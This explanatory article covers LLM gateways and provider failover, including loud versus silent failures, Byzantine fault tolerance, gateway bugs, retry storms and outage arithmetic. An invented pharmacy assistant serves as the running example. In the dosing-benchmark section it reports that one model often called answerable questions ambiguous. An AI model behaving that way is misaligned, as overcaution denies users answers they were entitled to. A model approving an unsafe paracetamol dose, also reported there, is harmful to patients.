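# Availability diversity and behavioral diversity when AI requests are routed across several providers

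## Two things a second AI provider might protect against

Most applications that use a large language model send each request over the internet to a company that runs the model. These companies have outages, so many developers keep a second provider in reserve and use software that switches to it when the first stops responding. This redundancy helps only if the second provider still works when the first has failed, and only if something detects when to switch. With language models, both conditions may not hold, because a model service can fail by returning nothing or by returning something false.

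A *model* is a trained AI system with a particular set of weights, the numbers that determine what it tends to answer. A *provider* is a company that serves one or more models over the internet, and several providers may serve the same model. A *gateway*, or router, is software between the application and the providers that translates requests, chooses where to send them and tries again when a call fails. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes several gateways, including LiteLLM, which supports more than 100 providers. LiteLLM offers applications an *OpenAI-compatible API*, an interface that accepts and returns messages in the format OpenAI introduced, so a developer can switch providers with little change to the code. *Failover* means sending a request to a backup after the first choice has failed, and the *fallback chain* is the ordered list of backups.

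### A pharmacy assistant on two bad days

The example in this section is an invented support assistant for a pharmacy chain's customers. The Canadian retailer Loblaw, which owns the Shoppers Drug Mart pharmacies, launched a real one called PC Chat in September 2026. By the company's count, it processed more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to The Canadian Press' *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). Customers can link their pharmacy records to PC Chat, and its medication information comes from product monographs, the reference documents on each drug. The invented assistant is not meant to describe how Loblaw built PC Chat. It sends its requests through a gateway, with provider A as first choice and provider B, which runs a different model, as backup.

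On Monday provider A goes down. A customer asks how long to wait between two doses of ibuprofen. The gateway sends the question to A, gets an error code or no reply within the time limit, and sends it to B. The customer waits a little longer than usual and gets an answer. Without B, every customer would see an error message until A recovered.

On Tuesday both providers are working. A customer asks whether he can take 2,000 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen in North America) at once, twice a day. A's model replies that he can, since the total stays within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg. The reply is fluent and prompt, and it carries the status code 200, the web's standard signal for success. The gateway passes it on. Provider B's model might have given the right answer, but the gateway never calls it because nothing the gateway monitors has gone wrong.

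In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) got this wrong answer from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, by asking it a question that someone had posted on Reddit. The model checked the daily total but missed the limit on a single dose, which is 1,000 mg under the rules they used. Their benchmark has 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. The eight models tested each approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. Most of the eight are small or old, but GPT-5.6-terra, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, still approved 14.9%. Giving the models a sheet of drug facts raised their accuracy, but it could also make them overlook when a question left out a necessary detail, such as the time of the last dose.

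Asking the same model again often works after an outage, because outages pass, but it is not much use against a wrong answer, which tends to come back whenever the request is repeated. Kousar and colleagues put every question to every model five times. GPT-5.6-terra's answers matched its own most common answer 93.6% of the time, yet that most common answer was correct on only 54.8% of the questions. Many of its errors were overcautious, and it often called a question ambiguous when the label gave a definite answer.

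A second paper by Pandey and Singh, *Failure Atlas* (2026), gives names to the two kinds of day. A *loud failure* shows up in status codes, timeouts or error messages. A *silent failure* arrives as a normal success and passes every standard health check, but its content is wrong or corrupted. Pandey and Singh work for a gateway vendor, Metriqual, and so have an interest in the subject, but the distinction does not depend on their measurements. Older literature uses "silent failure" for nearly the opposite thing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis and colleagues use it to mean that a system delivers nothing at all; they would call what happened on Tuesday an "unsignaled" failure of content.

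*Availability* here means the share of time, or of requests, for which a service returns a response. By that measure, availability on Tuesday was perfect. Avizienis and colleagues count the delivery of incorrect service as an outage, so Tuesday would count as an outage under their definition. When Pandey and Singh write that gateways have largely solved the availability problem, they mean availability in the first sense, where a well-formed response comes back even when one provider is down.

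### Availability diversity and behavioral diversity

The backup that rescued Monday had one property, and a backup that could rescue Tuesday would need another.

*Availability diversity* means having several sources of responses that are unlikely to be down at the same time. For two sources A and B, it is high when

$$P(\text{A is down and B is down at the same moment})$$

is low. The practical question behind the formula is how often B is up, given that A is down.

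*Behavioral diversity* means having several models that are unlikely to give wrong or harmful answers to the same request. For two models it is high when

$$P(\text{A's answer is bad and B's answer is bad on the same request})$$

is low, and the practical question is how often B's model would have answered well, given that A's answered badly.

"Availability diversity" and "behavioral diversity" are descriptive labels, not established technical terms. They describe a set of providers or models rather than a single one, and a set can have either property without the other. A set can also have either property without anyone using it. For example, the pharmacy's fallback chain may have had plenty of behavioral diversity that went unused on Tuesday.

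### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Engineers drew this distinction long before language models existed. The theory of fault tolerance, which deals with systems that have to keep working while some of their parts fail, separates *crash faults*, in which a part stops, from *Byzantine faults*, in which a part may do anything, including return a wrong result that looks right. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* imagines generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, with traitors among them. A Byzantine fault doesn't have to be malicious, and a malfunctioning circuit can cause one.

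*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives the number of replicas, or copies of one program on separate processors, that a service needs to survive the failure of up to *t* of them. If the replicas are *fail-stop*, meaning that a failing one halts in a way the others can detect, *t* + 1 are enough. The service can use the output of any replica that responds, because a fail-stop replica produces only correct output until it halts. If the failures can be Byzantine, the service needs 2*t* + 1 replicas and must take the majority's answer. Surviving one failure therefore takes two replicas in the first case and three in the second.

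A single good copy no longer suffices because nobody knows which copy it is. If one of two replicas gives a limit of 1,000 mg and the other gives 2,000 mg, there is no way to tell which is correct. Lamport and colleagues show the same difficulty with three generals. A lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander ordered a retreat. He would receive the same messages whether the traitor was the commander or the other lieutenant, so he cannot tell which of them it is.

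The number required for that problem is even higher. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that tolerating *n* faults takes 3*n* + 1 processors in general, or 2*n* + 1 with digital signatures. Computer scientists had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The extra processors are needed because a faulty processor may give different information to the others, which then have to agree among themselves. A gateway that sends the same request to every model and collects the answers itself avoids this complication, so Schneider's 2*t* + 1 is the closer guide.

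The pharmacy's failover is designed for fail-stop parts. The gateway treats the first response that arrives as good. This relies on an assumption that Lamport and colleagues describe as common, that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". They add that nobody can make this assumption where extremely high reliability is required. Schneider considers the fail-stop assumption sufficient for most applications but calls it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures. An assistant that tells people how much paracetamol to take is closer to a life-critical system than one that tracks parcels.

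The comparison with Byzantine faults fails in one respect. Majority voting assumes that all healthy replicas produce the same output from the same input, and that a wrong output comes from a replica that has malfunctioned. A model that approves 2,000 mg is running exactly as its weights determine, so it has not malfunctioned in that sense. A second copy on a new machine would tend to approve the same dose, and three copies could vote unanimously for the overdose.

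According to Avizienis and colleagues, a system can use channels of identical design to tolerate physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. To tolerate persistent design faults, the channels must perform the same function through separate designs, an approach they call design diversity. For a language model service, the weights are the closest equivalent to a design, and the provider's machines and networks are the hardware.

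### Same or different model, same or different infrastructure

A backup can therefore differ from the first choice in its model, its infrastructure, both or neither, and all four arrangements are common. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes how the gateway behind the company's Agentforce product handles a request to an OpenAI model that fails with certain error codes. The gateway retries it with the same model on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service. Pandey and Singh tested failover using software that gives OpenAI and Anthropic a common interface, so that the two companies' models could replace each other. They also mention Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to many models on a single cloud.

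| | Same infrastructure | Different infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The gateway repeats a failed call to the same model at the same provider. This can get past a dropped connection or a momentary overload. It does not help in a longer outage or against a wrong dose. | OpenAI first, with the same model on Azure OpenAI as backup (Salesforce). This could offer availability diversity. It offers practically no behavioral diversity. |
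| Different models | Two developers' models, both reached through Amazon Bedrock. This could offer behavioral diversity. An outage of the shared service takes away both models. | An OpenAI model first, with an Anthropic model as backup (Pandey and Singh). This could offer both kinds of diversity. |

The word "could" matters in every cell where it appears, because both infrastructure and models differ by degree. Two rival providers may rent from the same cloud company or depend on the same network service, so both can go down in a *common-cause failure*, one event that disables several supposedly separate components at once. Bedrock can move requests between regions, so the lower left cell is less fragile than a single data center. Models with different names and developers may still make the same mistakes.

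The pharmacy was already in the lower right cell, so moving there from the upper right cell would also have changed nothing for the customer on Tuesday.

### Two conditions for catching a wrong answer

A second model can protect that customer only if the models make mistakes on different requests and something compares or checks their answers.

The dosing benchmark shows why the first condition matters. Kousar and colleagues marked 114 of their questions as asking about a prohibited dose. GPT-5.6-terra approved 17 of these and Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, approved 16. If the two sets have no questions in common, each model withholds approval wherever the other wrongly gives it, so comparing their answers could expose every dangerous approval. If all 16 of Qwen's wrong approvals are among GPT-5.6-terra's 17, Qwen exposes only one of the 17. Statistically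 independent errors would overlap on two or three questions (17 × 16 / 114 ≈ 2.4). The two error rates are compatible with all of these cases, so establishing behavioral diversity requires checking which questions each model gets wrong, not just comparing their scores.

There is reason to expect two models' errors to be *correlated*, meaning that the models fail on the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having groups of AI models approve actions jointly, observes that Byzantine theory typically treats faulty members as part of a set prone to failure and does not model a blind spot that the members share. It cites Knight and Leveson's finding that even program versions from independent developers can fail together. Some requests may also be hard for every model. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026),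 in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, asked four chatbots whether the medication of 100 elderly patients needed adjusting to their kidney function. For the patients with the weakest kidneys, all four gave answers that carried a risk of mild harm. That group had only eight patients and the chatbots date from 2024, so the result is only a hint that models can share errors a second opinion would not catch.

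The second condition is easy to miss because Provider A's error code met it automatically on Monday. A wrong dose comes with no such code, so someone or something has to check the answer. That could be other models that vote on it, a fixed rule that blocks any single dose above the limit on the label, or a pharmacist. There is some evidence that combining models can work in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on cases that doctors had referred to specialists, and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Having several models work as a team improved the results of the general-purpose ones. However, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test, which a rule that scans for excessive doses would not catch.

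Even two models that never make the same mistake don't protect the customer from mistakes unless something checks their answers, because the customer gets the mistakes of whichever model answers. This can happen even when two calls run in parallel. Salesforce, for example, sends a second call when the first is slow, uses whichever answer arrives first, and cancels the other.

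## How a gateway detects a failure and switches provider

On Monday, the outward signs of a loud failure were enough for the gateway to switch the pharmacy's ibuprofen question from provider A to provider B. Following that question through the gateway shows where those signs come from and why the gateway did not react to the wrong paracetamol dose on Tuesday.

### One request from start to finish

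The application first writes the question in the common format, a short piece of JSON (a text format for structured data) containing the name of a model and the conversation so far. The conversation is a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" (the developer's instructions) or "user". The request can also include optional parameters such as *temperature*, which controls how much randomness there is in the choice of words. It may also describe *tools*, which are functions that the model can request the application to run, such as a search of the customer's prescriptions.

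The gateway then picks a *deployment*, a specific place where a model runs under a specific account. It can rule out some deployments before sending the request. According to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, LiteLLM skips deployments known to be text-only when the request contains an image. With an extra setting, it also skips deployments whose input limit is too small for the request.

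The gateway then translates the request, because providers use different formats. Anthropic's API rejects requests that don't set a maximum answer length, so LiteLLM adds one. Tool calls need more rearranging, because Anthropic's format puts them inside messages, while OpenAI's newer Responses API takes them as separate list items. LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* describes how the gateway moves them.

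Then the gateway sends the translated request and starts a clock.

| What the gateway sees | What it usually means | What the gateway usually does |
|---|---|---|
| No reply within the time limit | The provider is down, overloaded or just slow. | Tries again, then moves on |
| Status 429 | Too many requests: the customer has used up a quota, or the provider has run out of capacity. | Waits, or tries another provider |
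| Status 500 to 599 ("5xx") | Something broke on the provider's side. | Tries again, then moves on |
| Status 400 | The provider rejects the request itself. | Depends on the reason |
| Status 200 | The provider processed the request and sent a response. | Passes the response on |

How a gateway responds to a 400 error depends on the cause. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway service, returns the error straight to the application if the request is malformed, but if the prompt is too long for the model, it can try one that accepts longer prompts.

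After a timeout, a 429 or a 5xx error, the gateway usually tries again before it switches. LiteLLM's *Router* describes increasing waits after rate-limit errors and immediate retries after other errors. The gateway also keeps count, and a deployment that fails too often goes into *cooldown*, a set period in which the gateway sends it nothing. Once the retries run out, or no deployment is left outside cooldown, the gateway moves to the next entry in the fallback chain. In simplified form:

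```
for model in fallback_chain:
    repeat up to 1 + num_retries times:
        deployment = pick one that serves this model and is not in cooldown
        if there is none: go on to the next model
        reply = send(translate(request, deployment), time_limit)
        if reply.status == 200:
            return to_common_format(reply)    # whatever the answer says
        if the request itself is malformed:
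            return the error
        last_error = reply.error
        add 1 to the deployment's recent failures
        if they exceed allowed_fails: start its cooldown
        wait, if this kind of error calls for it
return last_error
```

A sample configuration in LiteLLM's documentation allows three retries and 10 seconds per call, and it puts a deployment in cooldown for 30 seconds once more than three calls have failed within that period. Suppose the pharmacy's gateway used these values, with a single deployment at provider A. If A returned errors at once, the customer would hardly notice the switch. If A accepted the connection and then hung, the customer could wait 40 seconds, through four 10-second calls, before the gateway tried B. According to LiteLLM's documentation, such limits apply to each attempt and not to the request as a whole. An app that times out after 30 seconds would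 therefore never receive the backup's answer.

While A is in cooldown, the gateway sends later customers' questions straight to B, so they don't wait for A to fail first. When the cooldown ends, the gateway sends the next customer's question to A, and the result shows whether A has recovered.

Finally, the gateway converts B's reply into the common format and returns it. The layout is the same whichever model wrote the text, so an application can't identify the model from the layout. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the response includes the model's name. LiteLLM's logs record the model the application requested and the number of fallbacks the gateway attempted.

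Streaming complicates this last step. Many applications show an answer as the model writes it, so if the connection breaks halfway, the customer has already seen part of A's answer. LiteLLM can fall back after a broken stream, but it warns developers not to assume that the switch will go unnoticed once the customer has seen some of the text.

Some gateways also test providers in the background instead of waiting for a customer's request to fail. The sample settings in LiteLLM's *Health Check Routing* schedule a test every 30 seconds. An operator can have the gateway ignore a 429 or a timeout in these tests, since such errors are usually brief. Provider A would have passed these tests all through Tuesday because it was answering normally.

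### Another provider of the same model, or another model

The pseudocode combines two kinds of switching that OpenRouter treats separately. *Provider failover* keeps the model but changes the company that serves it, and is on by default. *Model fallback* changes the model, and happens only if the developer has supplied an ordered list of alternatives. OpenRouter made model fallback opt-in because it considers the choice of model the developer's decision.

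If a provider returns a 5xx error or a 429, OpenRouter tries another provider of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has several. OpenRouter goes to the next model on the list only when all of the current model's providers have failed. If a prompt exceeds the model's input limit, OpenRouter goes to the next model, since changing the provider would not help. It also tries the next model when a moderation filter blocks a request, although a block is not an outage. OpenRouter goes through the list once, and if the last model fails too, the application gets that model's error.

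Provider failover uses only availability diversity. Model fallback can switch to a model with different weaknesses, but only after the first model fails in a way the gateway can detect. OpenRouter says that no fallback takes place if a model returns "garbage with a 200 status", and it advises developers to validate responses themselves where correctness matters.

Within provider failover, the order of providers is partly random. Under an earlier rule, OpenRouter put providers with no significant outage in the last 30 seconds first and chose among them at random, with weights inversely proportional to the square of their price. A provider charging $1 per million tokens (word fragments) was nine times as likely to get a request as one charging $3. The newer rule in OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* weights providers by their effective price, speed, wait before the first words, rate of 429s, rate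 of failures, and whether tool calls come back well formed, all measured from recent traffic. A provider with far more errors than the others gets no requests until it recovers. One that only lags behind still gets a small share of requests, so that OpenRouter can detect any improvement.

Of the measures on that list, the one for tool calls comes closest to checking content, but it checks only whether the call is well formed. If the pharmacy's model looks up the wrong drug in valid JSON, the call still counts as well formed.

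With LiteLLM, the gateway's operator sets the boundary between the two kinds of switching. An application asks for a *model group*, a name the operator gives to one or more deployments. Retries go to other deployments in the group, and fallbacks go to other groups in the order listed. The operator can write separate fallback lists for prompts that are too long, for content-policy errors and for everything else. If each group holds copies of just one model, this works much like OpenRouter's arrangement.

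LiteLLM allows a group to contain different models. In one of its examples, a group called "chat" has one OpenAI model as first choice and a different OpenAI model as backup. In an older example on the LiteLLM router page, a group named "gpt-3.5-turbo" consists of GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and the gateway picks the cheaper one. An application that asks for GPT-3.5 Turbo then gets its answers from Llama even though nothing has failed. A developer may not be able to tell from the group's name whether a backup is a different model, and has to read the configuration to find out.

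OpenRouter can detect trouble at a provider from the traffic of many customers, while a company that runs LiteLLM itself has data only from its own calls. If the company runs several copies of the gateway, they can pool their counts in a shared database.

A configured backup may also be unusable. Before each fallback, LiteLLM checks that the caller has permission to use the backup model and enough budget for it. If not, it skips that backup and, if there is no other, returns the first model's error. Earlier releases ran the fallback regardless of the caller's permissions, so a backup that used to work can stop working after an upgrade. LiteLLM recommends causing a real provider error in a test environment to see what happens. From version 1.85.0, its gateway server ignores the flags that developers used to simulate such errors.

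### What the common format covers

A gateway can switch between rival companies because they all accept roughly the same API format. *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2025) calls OpenAI's Responses API a de facto standard and compares it to HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. The paper, by engineers at Red Hat and Verizon, is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that develops internet standards. It expired in April 2026 and has no official standing. The draft advocates the format but notes that compatible providers may differ in model names, capabilities and limitations, and that applications must handle these differences themselves.

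The format determines where each part of a request and reply goes. A request has named parameters, descriptions of tools, and a list of messages with roles. A reply has the text, the reason the model stopped, and a count of the tokens used. If the model calls a tool, the reply gives the tool's name and the arguments as JSON. This is enough for a program written for one provider to read a reply from another.

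It does not guarantee that a parameter has any effect. Anthropic offers a layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists field by field what becomes of them. Some examples:

| In the request | What Anthropic's layer does |
|---|---|
| `seed`, a request for repeatable output | Ignores it |
| `logprobs`, a request for the probabilities behind the chosen words | Ignores it |
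| `strict`, a demand that tool calls follow the developer's schema exactly | Ignores it, so a tool call may not fit the schema |
| System messages in the middle of a conversation | Moves them to the front and joins them together |
| `temperature` above 1 | Lowers it to 1 |
| `temperature` below 1, with Claude 4.7 or a later model | Returns a 400 error |
| Audio or file input | Returns a 400 error |

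The errors can cause as much trouble as the omissions. Suppose the pharmacy's developer set the temperature to 0.2, hoping for more consistent dosing advice, and chose a recent Claude model behind this layer as the backup. The backup would reject every request from the assistant. A simple health check that left out the temperature would succeed, so the developer might not discover the problem until the first provider went down.

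Ignoring a field makes the failure harder to notice, because the caller gets a normal response. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK* shows that in October 2025 the layer stripped audio from requests and processed the rest, so the model would have answered without the recording. Anthropic now returns a 400 error, which lets the caller detect the failure.

When a parameter has no equivalent at the backup, the gateway must either drop the parameter or not send the request there. According to *Drop Unsupported Params*, LiteLLM raises an exception by default but can be set to drop the parameter silently. OpenRouter lets a provider ignore parameters it doesn't know unless the developer asks for full support, though it favors providers that support tools or a required output format. LangWatch drops tuning parameters and reports that it did so, but it refuses the request if dropping a parameter would observably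 change what the application gets. Dropping parameters improves availability because more backups can accept the request, but the backup may then answer a different request from the one the developer wrote.

None of these policies concerns the quality of the answer. Two providers can both comply with the format even if one approves taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once and the other advises against it. The same provider can also comply while giving both answers on different days. Chen and colleagues propose a header for a minimum quality threshold, but the router uses it to choose a provider, before there is an answer to judge. Their comparison with HTTP also holds here, because HTTP governs how a web page is transmitted, and a page full of false medical advice can comply with it.

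### A specification to check against

Engineers in other fields get more out of redundancy because they can often tell when a component isn't doing what it should. For example, the internet protocol TCP attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the data, to each segment it sends. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the segment if the numbers differ, so it can detect errors without interpreting the data.

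The Ethereum blockchain has several clients, written by separate teams in different programming languages, that all follow one public specification. Given the current balances and a block of new transactions, the specification determines exactly which balances must result. The block includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of that result. Each client processes the transactions itself, computes its own hash and rejects the block if the two don't match. Running several clients is useful because a disagreement about a block reveals that at least one client has a bug or the specification is unclear, and developers can work out which.

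Language models offer no signal this clear. Two good answers about ibuprofen can differ in every sentence. Agreement doesn't prove that answers are correct either, because both can contain the same mistake. Even one model's answers can vary between runs, as GPT-5.6-terra's did in Kousar and colleagues' dosing benchmark. A difference between two models' texts is therefore weak evidence of an error until the part that matters, such as the number of milligrams, is extracted.

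Specifications don't prevent every shared error. If every client team misreads the same sentence, all the clients will accept the same wrong block. Parts of a model's output can be checked against a specification too. A program can test whether a tool call fits its schema, and a developer can write a small specification for the application, such as a maximum single dose.

Such a rule can trigger failover. In Pydantic AI's *pydantic_ai.models.fallback*, part of a library for building AI applications, the developer can supply a function that checks a model's response and determines whether to try the next model. On Tuesday, a dose rule could have rejected A's reply and sent the question to B, much as an error code did on Monday. It would have been the first component in the chain to check the content of the answer, though it would have caught only the errors the developer had anticipated.

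### Failures that the gateway adds

So far the gateway has worked as designed. Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas* (July 2026), which distinguishes loud failures from silent ones, is mostly about cases where the software around the model goes wrong. It sorts failures by the layer of the system in which they start and by whether ordinary monitoring detects them. It has five layers and, so far, five entries.

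| Layer | Cataloged failure | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Network and transport | One blocking operation freezes the gateway for all requests | Loud |
| Streaming and protocol | The gateway merges separate tool calls | Silent |
| State and session | Simultaneous conversations overwrite each other's history | Silent |
| Model behavior | None | None |
| Governance and cost | A counter of active requests gets stuck at its limit | Loud |
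| Governance and cost | Many clients retry at the same moment (a retry storm) | Loud |

The merged tool calls come from a bug report about LiteLLM. When a model streams several tool calls in one turn, each fragment carries an index that identifies its call. Ollama, which runs models on the user's own machine, supplied the right indexes, but LiteLLM replaced them with its own. It restarted the count at every fragment, so every index was 0. The client then joined all the fragments, as the format requires when they share an index. If the pharmacy's assistant had looked up two drugs, the arguments would have come out as `{"drug": "ibuprofen"}{"drug": "warfarin"}`, which is not valid JSON.

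The status code was 200, and the client saved the damaged text in the conversation history. The error appeared only on the next turn, when the client sent the history back and the JSON failed to parse. This looked like a network problem. A developer found the cause by reading the raw fragments, and LiteLLM has since fixed it. The model and the provider had both worked correctly, so switching either one might not have helped.

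Explicit error codes can also mislead, as a stuck counter in LiteLLM shows. Some gateways limit how many requests may be in progress at once, adding one to a counter when a request starts and subtracting one when it ends. In the LiteLLM version behind this report, certain provider errors skipped the subtraction, so the count rose with each failure until it reached the limit. The gateway then rejected every request under that key with a 429, although nothing was in progress. An application would normally treat that 429 as a sign of heavy traffic. One user could clear the counter only by resetting the database by hand. A time limit on each count would have prevented the lockout.

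Pandey and Singh conclude from the catalog that the most severe failures are silent. That is plausible, but five entries cannot establish it. Only two of them are silent, and one of those arose in their own test software. The retry storm also came from their tests. They found the merged tool calls, the stuck counter and the frozen gateway by searching three gateways' public bug trackers. All three reports came from LiteLLM's tracker, which they attribute to its openness and wide use. They concede that they designed their tests to strain conversation history and retries, which is where they found failures. They also describe the frozen gateway inconsistently, as a slow database query during a health check in the main text and as a stalled image download in the appendix. Their employer's interest in the subject is another reason for caution.

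The catalog is better evidence that each of these things can happen than of how often they do. Tuesday's wrong dose would belong in the empty row, model behavior, where Pandey and Singh found no report that met their standard. They required a specific, verifiable case with a fully explained cause, and nobody can trace a bad answer to a line of code the way LiteLLM's developers traced the index. The row would therefore probably stay empty however often models gave wrong answers.

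### Retry storms

In a retry storm, failover machinery makes an outage worse. Pandey and Singh ran 100 agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, against a simulated provider. When the provider returned a 502 error, all 100 agents failed together, waited the same fixed interval and retried together. Each wave of retries hit the provider's rate limit, which caused more failures and another wave. Although the original fault was brief, 25% of the requests failed permanently. That percentage depends on the simulated provider's limit and the agents' settings, so it is not an estimate for real outages. Engineers have long known this mechanism as a *thundering herd*. With language models it can also be expensive, because a provider may charge for the part of an answer it generated before the failure.

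The standard remedy is *exponential backoff with jitter*, which means that the waits grow longer and include a random element. In a common version, a client that has already made *k* retries waits for a time drawn at random from

$$\left[\,0,\ \min(c,\ b \cdot 2^{k})\,\right]$$

before the next one, where *b* is a starting interval and *c* is a ceiling. With *b* at one second, the longest possible wait goes from 1 second to 2, 4 and then 8.

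The waits need both randomness and growth. If they doubled without any randomness, the 100 agents would still retry together, though less often. With random waits of up to 8 seconds, the agents would arrive at an average of about 12 per second instead of all at once. The waits also have to grow because spreading requests out does not add capacity. In the script that Pandey and Singh provide to reproduce the storm, the provider accepts 15 requests a minute, so 100 requests need more than six minutes even with perfect spacing. Clients that give up after a few short waits will fail there however much jitter they use.

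The paper also recommends a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops the gateway from sending requests to a failing provider. LiteLLM's cooldown does this for a single deployment. Its retry rules offer less protection. LiteLLM backs off exponentially after a 429 but retries other errors immediately, and those would include the 502 that set off the storm. An operator can set a minimum wait, but if every client waits exactly that long, they all retry at once. The same can happen when clients follow a 429 response's instruction to retry after a given number of seconds, which is 60 in an example from LiteLLM's *Proxy*.

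Switching providers helps only if the second provider can handle the load. If all 100 agents switch from provider A to provider B in the same second, their combined requests may exceed B's rate limit.

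## How much downtime a second provider removes

Suppose provider B can take the pharmacy's whole load whenever provider A fails. The assistant then goes down only when both providers are down at once, which is very rare if their outages are independent.

### The calculation for independent outages

Let *a* be a provider's availability, so that 1 − *a* is the share of time it is down. If outages at A and B are statistically independent, an outage at A makes one at B neither more nor less likely, and the probability that both are down is the product of the two shares. With *n* providers, the availability of the whole set is

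$$A = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)$$

A year has 8,760 hours, so a provider that is up 99.5% of the time is down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year. If two such providers fail independently, they are both down for 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. The second provider removes 99.5% of the downtime because it is up for 99.5% of the time that the first is down. A third independent provider of the same quality would cut the 13 minutes to about four seconds.

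Without independence, the probability that both are down is

$$(1 - a_A) \times P(\text{B is down} \mid \text{A is down})$$

If B were down during 10% of A's outages instead of 0.5%, the pair would be down for 4.4 hours a year instead of 13 minutes, even if B's overall availability were still 99.5%. This conditional probability can't be calculated from the two providers' uptime figures. Rival providers share some causes of failure, such as a cloud company that both rent from, so the 13-minute figure is optimistic.

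### What the 13 minutes leave out

The calculation also assumes that the switch is instant, that B has enough spare capacity, that B is an acceptable substitute and that the gateway itself never fails. A rough formula with these terms included is

$$\text{downtime} \approx D\,q + N\,d + G$$

where *D* is the time A is down in a year, *q* is the share of that time in which B cannot take over, *N* is the number of outages, *d* is the delay before the switch in each one, and *G* is the time the gateway is down. The 13 minutes come from setting *q* to 0.5% and both *d* and *G* to zero.

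*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of outages at AI services, counts 303 disruptions to Anthropic's developer services between January 2025 and October 2026, excluding those shorter than an hour or longer than a day. These disruptions lasted 2.8 hours on average. At that length, 44 hours of downtime a year would amount to about 16 outages.

A gateway that retries each failed request with another provider needs only seconds, but switching by hand takes far longer. GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a set of instructions for the company's engineers, says that an ordinary change of default model takes 30 to 60 minutes because it requires a new deployment. GitLab has added a faster override for emergencies. Sixteen delays of 45 minutes would leave the pharmacy with 12 hours of downtime.

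Someone also has to notice the outage first. Chang and Iyer report in *Detecting OpenAI & AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes* that Salesforce's engineers used to take over an hour to respond to a provider's failure, partly because providers' status pages can show a service as working when it is not. The engineers now send test prompts to the models and respond within 5 to 10 minutes. Even at that speed, 16 outages a year would add about two hours of downtime.

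Spare capacity can run out even when no provider is completely down. Wolfia, a company whose software answers questionnaires, relied mainly on Claude and also used a single region of Azure OpenAI. On 16 April the Azure region failed while Anthropic was rate-limiting Wolfia's requests, and Wolfia's service degraded. Other Azure regions were healthy, and service began to recover within half an hour once engineers moved traffic to one of them. Wolfia has since spread its Azure traffic over seven regions, which it says gives it about five times the capacity.

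A substitute can be unacceptable for legal reasons even if its answers are good. Chang writes in *Building AWS Bedrock Model Availability* that many of Salesforce's customers require their data to stay within a particular jurisdiction, so a gateway cannot send their European requests to a healthy data center in Virginia. A pharmacy with a similar rule for health records might be unable to use its backup even when the backup is running.

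The gateway can also go down. OpenRouter had a database outage of roughly 50 minutes in August 2025. According to Vercel, which sells a competing gateway, it was down again for 38 and 35 minutes on two days in February 2026. The three outages add up to about two hours in seven months.

A pharmacy that relied on such a gateway would therefore have a little over two hours of downtime a year, even if B worked perfectly as a backup whenever it was up. A pharmacy that switched by hand, and needed 5 to 10 minutes each time, would have about the same. That is ten times the 13 minutes, but 95% less than the 44 hours with A alone.

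### Two outages at OpenAI

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services degraded or failed, and the last took four hours and 22 minutes to recover. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new telemetry service meant to improve reliability. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of machines under Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to machines and keeps them running. Each cluster has a *control plane*, which administers it, and a *data plane*, where the models process requests. That afternoon, engineers rolled out the telemetry service to collect measurements from the control planes.

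The new service's configuration made every machine in a cluster run resource-intensive operations on the control plane, and these operations took more resources in larger clusters. In the large clusters, thousands of machines did this at once and overwhelmed the control planes. The data plane can run largely without the control plane, so the models could have kept running for a while. But OpenAI's services find each other through DNS, a system for looking up network addresses, and DNS depended on the control plane. For up to 20 minutes, machines kept using stored addresses, which hid the problem while the rollout continued. When these expired, the services lost contact with each other.

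Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, just as the first customers were affected. They had to remove the telemetry service, but that required access to the control planes, and the overload had locked them out. They shrank clusters, blocked access to the administrative interface and added servers to it until they regained access. The API had largely recovered by 5:36 p.m. and was fully back at 7:38 p.m. A test on a staging cluster the day before had shown no problem because only clusters above a certain size were vulnerable.

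Every step in this chain took place inside OpenAI's clusters. A second OpenAI model would have been a poor backup, since the rollout reached all the clusters in about half an hour. A provider with separate clusters never received the telemetry service and did not depend on OpenAI's DNS. A customer with such a provider in reserve could have kept working, as long as that provider had enough capacity for everyone who switched that afternoon.

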